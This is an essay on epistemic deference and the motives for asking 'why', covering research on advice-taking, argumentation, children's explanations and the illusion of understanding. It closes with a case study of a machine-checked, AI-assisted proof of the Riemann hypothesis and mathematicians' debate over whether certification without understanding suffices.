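Jäger points out that schoolteachers and professors usually want their pupils to see where they went wrong and where they were right, not simply to drop their own reasons and adopt the teacher's view. He calls someone who helps people in this way a Socratic authority. She gives them new reasons and shows them how much weight their old ones deserve. Like Plato's Socrates, she may not know the answer herself.

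In an earlier paper, *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Jäger contrasts this "Socratic approach" with Zagzebski's, which he calls "Hobbesian". The label fits Hobbes's account of commands but not his account of counsel, since he expected counsellors to give reasons.

Croce explains Jäger's objection with the example of a cook who thinks tuna for a tartare needs half an hour in the oven. A chef tells him not to cook it. He can adopt her belief at once, but he wants to learn how to make the dish, so he needs to hear that the recipe calls for raw tuna, cut into small cubes or strips and served with a sauce or salad.

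Croce thinks that preemption can still have a place in teaching. He imagines a child who believes that fish come up to breathe once a night, when nobody can see and catch them. The child's grandmother, who has no special knowledge of zoology, gives him a more reasonable explanation. He lets it replace his own and understands more than he did. But this works only because she explains how fish breathe. If she had only told him he was wrong, he would have had to give up his theory without getting a better one.

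### Asking why without reopening the question

The logic student and the cook suggest how asking for reasons could be compatible with trust. As Hempel observed, someone who asks for an explanation normally takes it for granted that the claim is true. The patient can set aside his own reasons, accept on the doctor's word alone that milk weakens the drug, and still ask what the milk does. He isn't using her answer to check her claim, so asking is consistent with deferring to her completely.

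The doctor can't tell from the word "why" whether he is doing this, but she may be able to tell from how he reacts to her answer. The table shows how three patients might react to three replies.

| The doctor's reply | He wants to be surer | He wants to understand | He suspects his case is different |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I've been right about this for twenty years." | Satisfied | Still curious | Still worried |
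| "Every trial agrees, but nobody knows why." | Satisfied | Disappointed, but still believes her | Satisfied only if the trials included people like him |
| "Calcium in the milk binds the drug." | Satisfied only if he can judge the chemistry | Satisfied if he can follow it | Can work out whether it applies to him |

If proof that the doctor is reliable would satisfy the patient, he wants confidence. Otherwise, he may want an explanation, or he may have information of his own to combine with hers, like the patient with the rash.

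A person's actions while waiting for an answer are another clue to whether he doubts the advice. A patient who puts the milk back in the fridge and then asks why has accepted the advice. Bocheński wrote that when the instructor set off, he wondered what to do, which suggests that his question was partly about whether the instructor was right.

Even a hearer who asks only for an explanation may end up doubting the claim, because explanations can be checked. Suppose the instructor had answered that 5,500 feet was enough because no hill on the route rose above 4,000. If Bocheński's chart showed a hill of 6,000 feet, he would have discovered a dangerous mistake without looking for one. He could hardly have caught it from the instruction alone. He would also have a reason to think he knew something the instructor didn't, so by Grundmann's conditions he should stop deferring.

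An adviser therefore takes a risk when she explains herself, even to someone who trusts her completely. A sceptic can exploit this by pretending to be curious about how something works when he really wants to find a flaw in it.

Keren's babysitter example suggests how trust and curiosity can go together. Keren's account rules out precautions, but not every question that might reveal an error. Parents who ask the babysitter what their child had for supper may discover that she forgot to feed him. They are taking a precaution if they ask in order to catch her out, but not if they ask because they like hearing about his evening. Similarly, a patient who asks what milk does to a drug may uncover a mistake without looking for one.

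### What it costs to ask

Someone asked for reasons can't see the asker's motive, and may take the question badly. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that it is an insult not to be believed, and may be an injury too. Malcolm (2018), in *How to Insult and Compliment a Testifier*, argues that whether disbelief is an insult depends on the hearer's reason for it. It may insult a speaker when the hearer judges her incompetent or insincere, but a hearer can reject what she says without judging her to be either.

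Asking for reasons doesn't necessarily show a lack of trust. As Austin noticed, "How do you know?" can express either a challenge or respectful curiosity, and most lecturers welcome questions. A patient can help the doctor recognize curiosity by saying, "I'll do that, but I'd love to know why."

Even a polite question can do harm if the speaker can't answer it. Austin cautioned that people often know things without being able to say how. Werkheiser (2014), in *Asking for Reasons as a Weapon*, argues that a listener who insists on reasons will wrongly conclude that such people don't know what they are talking about. In extreme cases, the speakers may come to agree with the listener and give up something they knew.

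Suppose a nurse issues 100 warnings that patients are about to get worse, and 90 of them are right. She can give reasons for only half of her warnings, and those she can explain are no more accurate than the others. A doctor who acts only on the warnings she can explain will avoid 5 false alarms but miss 45 patients who are about to get worse.

Werkheiser argues that people ask for reasons more often when a speaker belongs to a marginalized group or an idea challenges the status quo. If he is right, a pattern of questions can be unfair even when each question sounds reasonable. For example, a patient might ask a young woman doctor for her evidence, saying he is only being careful, but take her older male colleague's word on the same sort of question. Werkheiser advises taking great care when asking for reasons.

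Some advisers may prefer not to give reasons. In a well-known story, the eighteenth-century English judge Lord Mansfield advised a general who was about to become governor of a West Indian island and would have to decide legal cases there without any legal training. Mansfield told him to do what he thought justice required but never to give his reasons, because his judgement would probably be right but his reasons would certainly be wrong. Bocheński's instructor may likewise have been able to fly the route perfectly but not to explain it. But Mansfield's advice is only as good as the governor's judgement, and it would be just as useful to a governor who took bribes and wanted to hide why he ruled as he did.

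## How people respond to advice with and without reasons

Mansfield's governor could keep his reasons to himself because people had to obey his rulings anyway, but people can ignore an adviser. Psychologists have measured how closely people follow advice, mostly in experiments where the adviser gives a number and no reason.

### Moving towards someone else's number

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. A computer then showed them each question again, with their own estimate and one from another student, and they could change their answer. They earned a small bonus for every final estimate that was more accurate than average. The usual measure of how much someone used the advice is

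weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

A student who ignores the advice gives it a weight of 0, and one who adopts it fully gives it a weight of 1. In Yaniv's sample question, the student has guessed 1905 for the canal and the adviser says 1830. If the student changes the guess to 1885, it has moved 20 of the 75 years toward the advice, a weight of 0.27, which was the average in the experiment. The canal opened in 1869, so a weight of 0.48 would have given the correct year.

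Of the 30 students, 28 gave the advice an average weight below one half, even though the advisers came from the same sort of student population and were about as accurate. Yaniv calculated that the best weight would have averaged 0.44. The students' small moves still cut the average error from 56 years to 45, and moving further would have reduced it by only another 3% to 6%. The weights varied widely. In 58% of the answers the students gave the advice a weight of 0.3 or less, but in 22% they went most or all of the way to the adviser's date.

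Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion. They ran three studies on how people weigh advice and one on how much people would pay for it. People could tell good advisers from poor ones but gave too little weight to advice from both. People also formed opinions of an adviser's reliability quickly, and an adviser could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

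Yaniv thinks this happens because people know their own reasons but not the adviser's. The student who guessed 1905 may remember something she once read about steamships, but she doesn't know why the adviser said 1830. In support of this, the students who knew more history gave the advice less weight (0.20, compared with 0.33 for the others), presumably because they had more reasons of their own. If Yaniv is right, people could use advice better when it came with reasons, because they could see how much weight it deserved. They would be asking "why?" to work out how confident they should be.

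Later experiments have cast doubt on this explanation. Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, tested it against the idea that people overrate their own ability, and found that neither adequately explained the result. People tended to average two estimates when both came from others, but when one was their own, they often ignored the other.

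Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, tested whether people favour their own answers because they remember the reasons for them. They asked people to estimate life expectancy in eight countries, then showed them their own answers next to another participant's. For one or two of the countries, the experimenters secretly swapped the labels, so that the participant's own answer was labelled as advice. Most people didn't notice. If remembered reasons were the cause, people should have favoured the number labelled as advice, giving it a weight above one half.

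People gave the supposed advice a weight of 0.39 in the first experiment and between 0.22 and 0.29 in the other three. They still preferred whichever number they thought was theirs, but less strongly than on the honest questions. There, they gave the advice a weight of between 0.16 and 0.23. The preference held even when the experimenters told people to answer as quickly as possible, which left them little time to invent reasons for the number. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues suggest that people are cautious by default about what others tell them because other people's interests differ from their own, and that trust or a good argument can overcome this caution.

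The trick probably works best on questions about which people have few reasons for their answers. Someone who estimates life expectancy in Brazil at 72 may be able to say hardly anything in support of that number, but would be harder to fool about a diagnosis he had spent a week thinking about. So the experiment shows that people favour their own opinions even without access to the reasons for them, but access could still matter when they do have reasons.

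These results also say less about the patient with the tetracycline than they might seem to. He may have had no opinion about milk before the doctor gave hers, and Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) found that people who hadn't formed their own estimate first gave other people's estimates a largely unbiased hearing. And his adviser isn't a fellow student. *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter, points out that when the adviser is an expert, even equal weighting gives her too little. If two people's errors are independent and neither leans in one direction, the best weight for the advice is

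s² / (s² + a²),

where s is the typical size of the hearer's error and a the typical size of the adviser's. A patient whose errors are three times as large as his doctor's should give her estimate a weight of 0.9. An average of 0.27 among equals can't tell us how close patients come to that.

### Whether an argument works without confidence

None of those participants heard an argument. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, studied what happens when people hear one. They used puzzles that most people get wrong, but for which a short argument can prove the right answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

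In the first experiment, 42 students in Paris solved three such puzzles. After each one, they read a printed argument from another participant, with no sign of who that person was or how sure they had been. Students who had the wrong answer and read an argument for the right one changed their minds in 18 of 40 cases. In the 35 cases where a student had the right answer and read an argument for the wrong one, none changed their mind.

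The second experiment used a harder puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't, and if she isn't married, Paul is looking at her. Most people answer that nobody can tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. Of 166 people who gave this wrong answer, 65 switched after reading the argument, and 62 of those could then explain the right answer correctly.

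How sure people had been at the start made almost no difference to whether they changed their minds. Of the more confident half, 42% did, compared with 36% of the less confident half, a gap that could easily be due to chance. People who had thought their reasons especially good were more likely to give them up (46%, compared with 30%). Those who switched were responding to more than the style of the argument. When the experimenters changed the question so that "cannot be determined" was correct, and presented the same argument, only one person in 26 accepted it.

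An argument on paper has no tone of voice, so the researchers also watched people argue face to face. They had 98 Swiss students try the puzzle about Linda alone and then in groups of three to five. The share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. The analysis included eleven groups in which somebody had found the answer alone. Every member of those groups adopted it, although in four of them the person who had found it wasn't the most confident. Of the 55 students who had the right answer after the discussion, 31 then solved two new puzzles by themselves. They couldn't have done this just by repeating the group's answer, because "yes" was wrong for one of the new puzzles.

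Confidence had more influence in some other cases. On two arithmetic problems, groups of French ten-year-olds reached the right answer in 11 of the 12 cases where the child who had it wasn't the single most confident. On a third problem, about a stamp collector who buys and sells the same stamp, they did so in only 4 of 7 such cases. Trouche, Sander and Mercier suggest that children may find it hard to contradict a confident classmate whose wrong answer seems obviously right. They also describe a 1997 experiment in which pairs worked on easy mathematical problems. The more confident member was wrong in 12 pairs, and 7 of those pairs adopted the wrong answer.

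Claidière, Trouche and Mercier compare bare answers with reasoned ones more directly in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*. They gave large groups a reasoning problem with a counterintuitive answer. The right answer spread when people could discuss the problem, but hardly or not at all when they could only show each other their answers. So when a claim seems obviously wrong, reasons can persuade people who would not accept the conclusion alone.

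These puzzles are unusual because anyone can check the argument on the spot, whereas most patients have to take the chemistry on trust. Most people in the second experiment kept their wrong answer even after seeing a perfect argument. The argument about Linda is both evidence that the answer is "yes" and an explanation of why. The people it persuaded had disagreed at first, so the result shows that they came to understand more, but not whether they had wanted to.

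### Children who don't get an answer

Children often ask "why?", usually about things they have no reason to doubt. In *Preschoolers' Search for Explanatory Information Within Adult–Child Conversation* (2009), Brandy Frazier, Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman studied how children react to the replies, using recordings of everyday conversations with six children aged two to four. After an explanation, the children more often agreed or asked a further question. After a reply that explained nothing, they more often repeated their question or made up an explanation themselves.

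The researchers then tried to produce such conversations in a laboratory with 42 children aged three to five. According to Live Science, a news website, they showed the children odd things, such as a box of crayons that were all red and a story about a boy who pours orange juice on his cereal. When a child asked why the boy did that, the adult might explain that he thought the jug had milk in it, or she might say that she likes milk on her own cereal, which is friendly and on topic but doesn't answer the question. The children reacted in the same ways as in the recordings.

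A child who only wanted attention should have been equally happy with either reply. The child also wasn't checking whether the boy had really used orange juice, because she had seen it in the book. This makes the experiment better evidence of a wish for explanations than anything in the research on advice. Live Science also reports preliminary results from Frazier suggesting that children can get too much detail, so they may want a certain amount rather than as much as possible.

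Some replies look like explanations but only repeat the question, as when an adult says that it rains because water comes down from the sky. Corriveau and Kurkul (2015) had three- and five-year-olds listen to one person give such circular explanations and another give proper ones. The five-year-olds preferred the proper explanations, but the three-year-olds did so only when the explanations were short. Both groups then preferred to get new explanations from the person who had given proper ones, but only the five-year-olds also preferred to learn the names of unfamiliar objects from her.

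The five-year-olds seem to have taken a good explanation of rain as a sign that the person knew things in general, including unrelated things such as the name of a strange object. The three-year-olds seem to have noticed only who could give explanations. An adult may draw both conclusions at once.

Children can also tell whether an informant has good reason to sound sure. Birch, Severson and Baimel (2020), in *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue*, showed them videos of two women who confidently named the animal pictured inside a closed box, though only one had looked. From about the age of four, children preferred to learn from the woman who had looked. They were much slower to see that a person can be right to hesitate. When both women were hesitant, even seven- and eight-year-olds gave no extra credit to the one who hadn't looked and so had good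 reason to be unsure.

*Children's success at detecting circular explanations and their interest in future learning* (2017) examines this question in older children. In its first study, 53 children aged six, eight and ten heard explanations about animals they were unlikely to know, such as pangolins. All the age groups preferred proper explanations to circular ones when they heard them side by side, though the six-year-olds did so less consistently. The children who rated the circular explanations as poor were also more interested in learning more about the animals. These children may just have been keener or cleverer, although a second study found that verbal intelligence couldn't fully account for the link. The simpler explanation is that children who don't notice their question is still unanswered have no reason to keep asking.

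Most of this research has the weakness that it measures which source a child picks. *The quest for truth* (2025), a study of how children respond to surprising claims, points out that experimenters usually present two people who contradict each other and immediately ask the child whom she believes. Outside the laboratory, she more often has one source, whom she trusts, and time to go and ask questions. In the study itself, children responded differently to a surprising claim depending on who made it.

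### "Because I have to make copies"

A famous experiment seems to show that adults, unlike preschoolers, don't notice when an explanation is empty. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) studied 120 people using a photocopier in a library at the City University of New York. As each person was about to put money in, an experimenter asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush". The rest heard "because I have to make copies", which adds no information because everyone uses a photocopier for that. The experimenter had either 5 or 20 pages to copy. The favour counted as small if she had fewer pages than the other person, and large if she had more. The table shows how many people agreed.

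| | No reason | "because I have to make copies" | "because I'm in a rush" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 9 of 15 (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Large favour | 6 of 25 (24%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but had no effect when the favour was large. Langer and colleagues concluded that people often follow a kind of script, in which they agree to a favour if they are given a reason, and consider what the reason says only if agreeing would take some effort.

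The experiment has become much better known than its table of results. In the blog post *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) discusses a news story claiming that the word "because" could make readers 50% more influential. The story drew on a business book whose author claims that the word itself persuades people and the reason doesn't matter. The results for large favours contradict that claim, since the word itself had no effect there.

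Gelman also shows how little data there is. With small and large favours combined, 37.5% of people agreed without a reason, 50% with the empty one and 62.5% with the real one. Agreement was 12.5 percentage points higher with the empty reason than with none, but the standard error was 11, so chance alone would often produce a difference of that size. For small favours the gain was 33 points with a standard error of 14, which is stronger evidence, but it amounts to five people. For the theory to hold, the empty reason must also work better for small favours than for large ones, and that difference is 33 points with a standard error of 19.

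Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, tried to repeat the result in three studies at photocopiers, with 82, 42 and 96 people. People agreed less often when the person asking said "because I don't want to wait" than when she said "because I feel really sick", which is hard to explain if people hear only the "because". Two of the studies included the original requests, and neither reproduced the original pattern. But Folkes also used reasons of her own, so the replication was only partial. Langer and colleagues answered that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, a much weaker claim than the one in the business book.

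Even if the original photocopier result is right, it concerns whether people will let a stranger go first, which they can do without believing anything in particular. Something similar might happen at the doctor's surgery. A patient who is prescribed pills and told "avoid milk, because it's bad with these" could nod and go home, and he would lose very little by doing so. He would probably listen more carefully to the reason for an operation, as people at the photocopier perhaps did when the stranger had a thick pile of paper.

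### Feeling that one understands

People may also listen carefully to a reason and wrongly think they understand. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked Yale graduate students to rate how well they understood devices such as a zip, a flush toilet and a cylinder lock. The students then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell, and fell further when they had to answer a question that depended on the mechanism, such as how somebody could pick the lock.

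Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. General overconfidence alone doesn't explain it, because people's ratings fell much less when they were tested on capital cities, film plots, or procedures such as baking biscuits. Someone who doesn't know a capital usually notices at once that nothing comes to mind, but someone asked how a lock works can picture the key turning and mistake that for knowing what happens inside. The patient who says "I see" when he hears about the calcium may be making the same mistake.

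Irrelevant detail can produce a similar feeling. For *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg, Keil and colleagues gave people short accounts of psychological findings, such as that people who know a fact tend to overestimate how many others know it. Some accounts explained the finding, while others only restated it. Half of each kind also mentioned brain scans or brain areas, which added nothing to the logic. On a scale from −3 to +3, 81 people without training gave the accounts that only restated the finding an average of −0.73 without the neuroscience and +0.16 with it. Students taking a neuroscience course were also more satisfied with accounts that mentioned the brain, but experts in the subject weren't.

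These poor explanations were much like the circular ones that the children in Dallas and elsewhere had heard. Adults disliked them too when they contained no neuroscience, but adding a few words about the frontal lobes was enough to hide the fault. In *The Seductive Allure Is a Reductive Allure* (2016), Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor found the same effect in other sciences. People preferred explanations that included irrelevant information from a more basic science, as when an account of something in biology mentions chemistry.

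People can feel that they understand something even when they have heard no explanation of it. In *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb (2016) described invented natural phenomena to people, telling some that scientists had fully explained them and others that scientists hadn't. Nobody heard the explanation itself. People who were told that scientists understood the phenomenon rated their own understanding higher, but not if they were also told that the scientists were keeping the explanation secret. Sloman and Rabb think that people don't clearly separate what they know from what others know, as long as they could in principle access that knowledge.

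A patient might therefore feel less need to ask why if his doctor says "we know exactly how this works" than if she says nobody knows. He would have learned that somebody could explain it to him, but that wouldn't help him decide about yoghurt.

In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen draws on findings like these to argue that people treat a feeling of clarity as a signal that they have thought enough about a question. They need some such signal because nobody has time to settle every question beyond doubt. Stopping when things feel clear usually saves time, but it also means that anyone who can make people feel they understand something when they don't can get them to stop inquiring too early. Conspiracy theories do this by explaining everything at once. Nguyen thinks the simple numbers institutions use to rank people and performance can do it too.

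Nguyen makes a philosophical argument and doesn't test whether the feeling makes people stop inquiring. The pangolin study modestly supports the argument, since the children who accepted circular answers were less curious. If Nguyen is right, experimenters can't find out what people wanted from an explanation by asking whether it satisfied them.

### Curiosity without doubt

Tania Lombrozo and Emily Liquin study the state that makes people look for explanations, which they call explanation-seeking curiosity. Their review, *Explanation-Seeking Curiosity in Childhood*, observes that most research on curiosity has been about other things people want to find out, such as plain facts. In *A Functional Approach to Explanation-Seeking Curiosity* (2020), they ran three studies with 867 adults, who rated how curious they were about the answers to why-questions. Surprise and novelty made people more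 curious, but the best predictors were how much they expected to learn and how useful they thought the answer would be. One group of correlated ratings concerned whether the explanation would apply to other cases, as the patient needs it to when he looks at his antacid.

If people asked why only to settle a doubt, we wouldn't expect their curiosity to depend on how useful the answer would be in other cases. Surprise is harder to interpret, because people may be surprised by a fact they fully accept or by one they half suspect isn't true, and ratings alone don't distinguish the two.

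The other experiments do less to separate the desire for confidence from the desire for understanding. In the research on advice, people had good reason to doubt a stranger's guess about the Suez Canal. In the puzzle experiments, they thought the answer was wrong. The preschoolers in the orange juice experiment didn't doubt what they had seen, but they weren't taking anyone's word for it. None of these experiments shows what people want from a source they already trust completely. Other motives also need to be ruled out. *Trust is a two way street* (2025) lists several reasons for seeking advice that are unrelated to accuracy, including sharing responsibility for a decision and getting emotional support. In the interview *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, Mercier suggests that some people turn to conspiracy theories partly because they find it unsatisfying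 just to accept what the authorities say.

To test whether people ask for reasons because they want to understand, an experimenter would have to remove any doubt that the claim is true and see whether they still ask. A source's perfect record leaves a little doubt. If she has been right 200 times out of 200, Laplace's rule puts the chance that she is right next time at 201/202, or 99.5%, and a cautious person could still want evidence. A better test would use a claim that the experimenter can put beyond doubt without explaining why it is true.

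Any three-digit number written twice in a row, such as 847,847, divides exactly by 7, 11 and 13. Suppose a tutor with a perfect record tells this to two groups of people. The first group has only her word, while the second also watches a computer confirm it for all 900 three-digit numbers. The experimenter then offers everyone a bet that wins £1 if the claim is true and loses £100 if it is false, which makes sense only for someone at least 99% sure. Only those who accept continue, and they can spend some of their participation fee on either another check or an explanation.

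If people ask why mainly because they still have doubts, the second group should pay much less for the explanation than the first. If they ask because they want to understand, both groups should pay about the same for the explanation, and the second group should pay almost nothing for another check.

The explanation is that writing a three-digit number twice multiplies it by 1,001, which is 7 × 11 × 13. Someone who understands this can work out what happens when a two-digit number is written three times. That multiplies it by 10,101, which is 3 × 7 × 13 × 37, so the result is always divisible by 7 and 13 but not always by 11. Someone who knows only the original fact, even if they are certain of it, would have to guess. The experimenter could tell half of each group beforehand that they would be asked a question like this, with a prize for the right answer. The extra amount this half paid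 for the explanation, compared with the other half, would measure how much they wanted to be able to apply it.

The people who had no warning but still paid would most resemble the patient who puts the milk back in the fridge and then asks why. Some of them might pay only because they are bored, so the experimenter should also offer an unrelated interesting fact of the same length at the same price.

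## The Riemann hypothesis: a proof checked by machine before anyone understood it

In the imagined experiment with three-digit numbers, some people see a computer prove a claim beyond doubt but still have no idea why it is true. In November 2026, mathematicians ended up in nearly the same position with the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question in their subject. A machine-checked proof settled it within about a day, but nobody could explain it. If people asked for reasons only to become more certain, mathematicians should have had little left to ask.

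### What the hypothesis states

The hypothesis is about prime numbers, those like 2, 3, 5 and 7 that have no factors except one and themselves. Primes get rarer among larger numbers. Near a large number x, roughly one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, and this gives an estimate of how many primes there are below x. Below a million there are 78,498, and the estimate is about 130 too high. If the hypothesis is true, the primes never stray too far from the expected pattern, as Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, puts it. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld worked out how far "too far" is. He proved that if the hypothesis is true, then for every x from 2,657 upwards

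error in the estimate < √x × ln x / 8π,

which is about 550 for a million.

Bernhard Riemann's own version, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the primes. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) gives the usual statement, which is that all the function's zeros (the points where it equals zero), apart from some "trivial" ones, are complex numbers with real part 1/2, so they lie on one vertical line on a graph. A zero anywhere else would mean that the count of primes sometimes strays much further from the estimate.

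Yates remembers that everyone believed the hypothesis but nobody could prove it. Computers had already found trillions of zeros, all on the critical line. That was good evidence that the hypothesis was true, but it didn't explain why, just as the mariners' records didn't explain the tides.

### Seventeen million lines of code

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, posted a four-page note saying he believed he had discovered a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, the company's AI system. The proof also covered the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that help mathematicians count primes of particular kinds, such as those ending in 7. It had 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, written in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Jay (2026) reported in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*,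 for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, that only one of the files contained any comments.

There was no paper. Alpöge wrote that one would run to more than 250,000 pages and would be inappropriate to post. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge admitted three days later that the figure was a joke. The true length was about 60,000 pages.

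Other people started checking the code at once. Sutherland logged the tests he ran at MIT in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By 16:43 London time that afternoon, all the files had compiled without an error. Shortly after seven, a separately written checking program accepted the whole proof in less than half an hour. The next day, the communities that maintain the Lean language and Mathlib, its main library of definitions and theorems, announced "full confidence" in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

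### What a Lean check guarantees

A Lean proof spells out every step from the axioms to the conclusion. A fairly small program, the kernel, then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. This check doesn't require anyone to understand the argument. If the kernel works properly and accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, even if the 17 million lines look strange to a reader.

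This still leaves some things to trust, including the statement of the theorem. Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explained the danger in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena. He gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the lines state something false. That slip would do little harm, because no proof of a false statement would pass the check. A slip that made the statement too easy to prove would be worse, because a valid proof of the wrong theorem would pass.

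For the Riemann hypothesis the risk is small. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had gone over it, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Alpöge wrote the statements about L-functions himself. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause to show what each clause rules out, and a reader can do the same because they take up only twenty-odd lines. Other theorems have statements that are harder to check. When the company Axiom Math produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the definitions behind the statement ran to about 5,600 lines. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the most irregular groups.

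The kernel could also be faulty. Buzzard mentions that Lean has had a bug that can let a false proof through. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore also ran checkers written by other people in other programming languages. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, as long as set theory is sound. A bug in one program is unlikely to turn up in all the others, so the checkers' agreement is strong evidence that the proof is valid, much as agreement between two advisers is when they rely on separate evidence. But all the checkers started from the same formal statement, so their agreement is no evidence that it means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Somebody has to read the statement to check that.

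Suppose a cautious mathematician puts the remaining chance of a flaw at one in ten thousand. Understanding the proof could then add at most a hundredth of a percentage point to her confidence. In practice it might add nothing, because the chance of making a mistake while working through 60,000 pages is much higher than one in ten thousand.

### What mathematicians said was missing

Buzzard told *The Register*, a technology news site, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in *After the heroes*, McBurnett, 2026). *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Scott Aaronson, whose work on agreement came up earlier, expected the proof to stand because a Lean certificate is the strongest check there is. But he also expected mathematicians to be dissatisfied with 17 million lines of code, and thought distilling the ideas would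 take years.

The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed three AI-assisted results that appeared on the same day, from most to least "digested". The first was a readable proof that the equations for an idealized fluid can break down. The second was a similar proof for fluids with viscosity, whose general strategy people could see but which still needed to be written up properly. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came last. All three came with Lean code, so Tao was evidently not ranking them by how certain they were.

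Some people thought Alpöge should have waited. Brian Conrad, a number theorist, told *The New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, disagrees in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026). He tells his students that understanding is the goal, but he asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash. He thinks Conrad has in mind a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it. Calegari compares Alpöge to somebody who finds a book containing a proof in an endless library and takes it off the shelf (he later regretted the comparison because it made Alpöge sound too passive). Other people can now try to read the book, and Calegari concludes, "Now the work on RH can begin."

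Mathematicians had argued about a computer proof before. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Their proof relied on a computer to check nearly two thousand cases, and many mathematicians disliked it. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston thought their dislike came from a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof and had little to do with doubt about the theorem.

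It was hard to be sure of that at the time, because there were decent grounds for doubting the proof: programs have bugs, and nobody could repeat the computer's work by hand. It was 2005 before Georges Gonthier completed a version that a proof assistant could check from beginning to end. For the Riemann hypothesis, the strongest available check came first. It was over within about a day, and Buzzard was still complaining that nobody knew why the theorem was true. Thurston's reading fits this case better than the one he wrote about.

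But mathematicians may have had another motive. Their careers and reputations depend on proving things, and someone who fears being replaced by a machine has an obvious reason to say that the machine missed the point. What people did next is better evidence than what they said. On 21 November Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, finished his own check of the code and found no errors. The same day he posted 164 pages trying to explain the proof, and the day after that he posted 265. Admittedly, AI systems did much of the writing, so the explanation took him less work than it would have a year or two earlier.

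### Credit for explaining

For most of the history of mathematics, a proof gave both the evidence and the explanation. Nobody could produce a long proof without grasping at least some of the ideas that made it work, so a new proof was a good sign that somebody understood something new. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) argues that the real goal is human understanding, and that proofs stop being a useful proxy for it once people can generate them without understanding. He proposes giving a compelling "motivated explanation" academic credit comparable to what mathematicians used to get for proving an open problem.

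Tao makes a similar proposal in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), a lecture to that summer's International Congress of Mathematicians. McBurnett quotes him as wanting less emphasis on being first to solve a problem and more on "proof digestion", which includes explaining, refereeing and publishing a proof. Tao calls the last stage canonicalization, when a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof", and considers it the most valuable. As *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) summarizes his view, AI is already strong at generating proofs and improving quickly at verifying them, while the later stages still need sustained human involvement.

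### Whether a certificate is enough

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) go further and deny that a certified answer solves a mathematical problem. Their paper *After Math*, written in September, discusses an AI proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. It distinguishes two notions of proof and holds that a genuine proof satisfies both. On the logical notion, a proof is a valid deduction that a machine can check. On the intelligible notion, it consists of ideas that mathematicians can grasp, share and use to make further progress. The philosophers compare an answer alone to the "42" that a computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* gives as the answer to life, the universe and everything.

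Mathematicians accept a great deal on the testimony of colleagues in other fields. In their article *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede say they think proof is special because, in principle, anyone can check it without trusting anybody.

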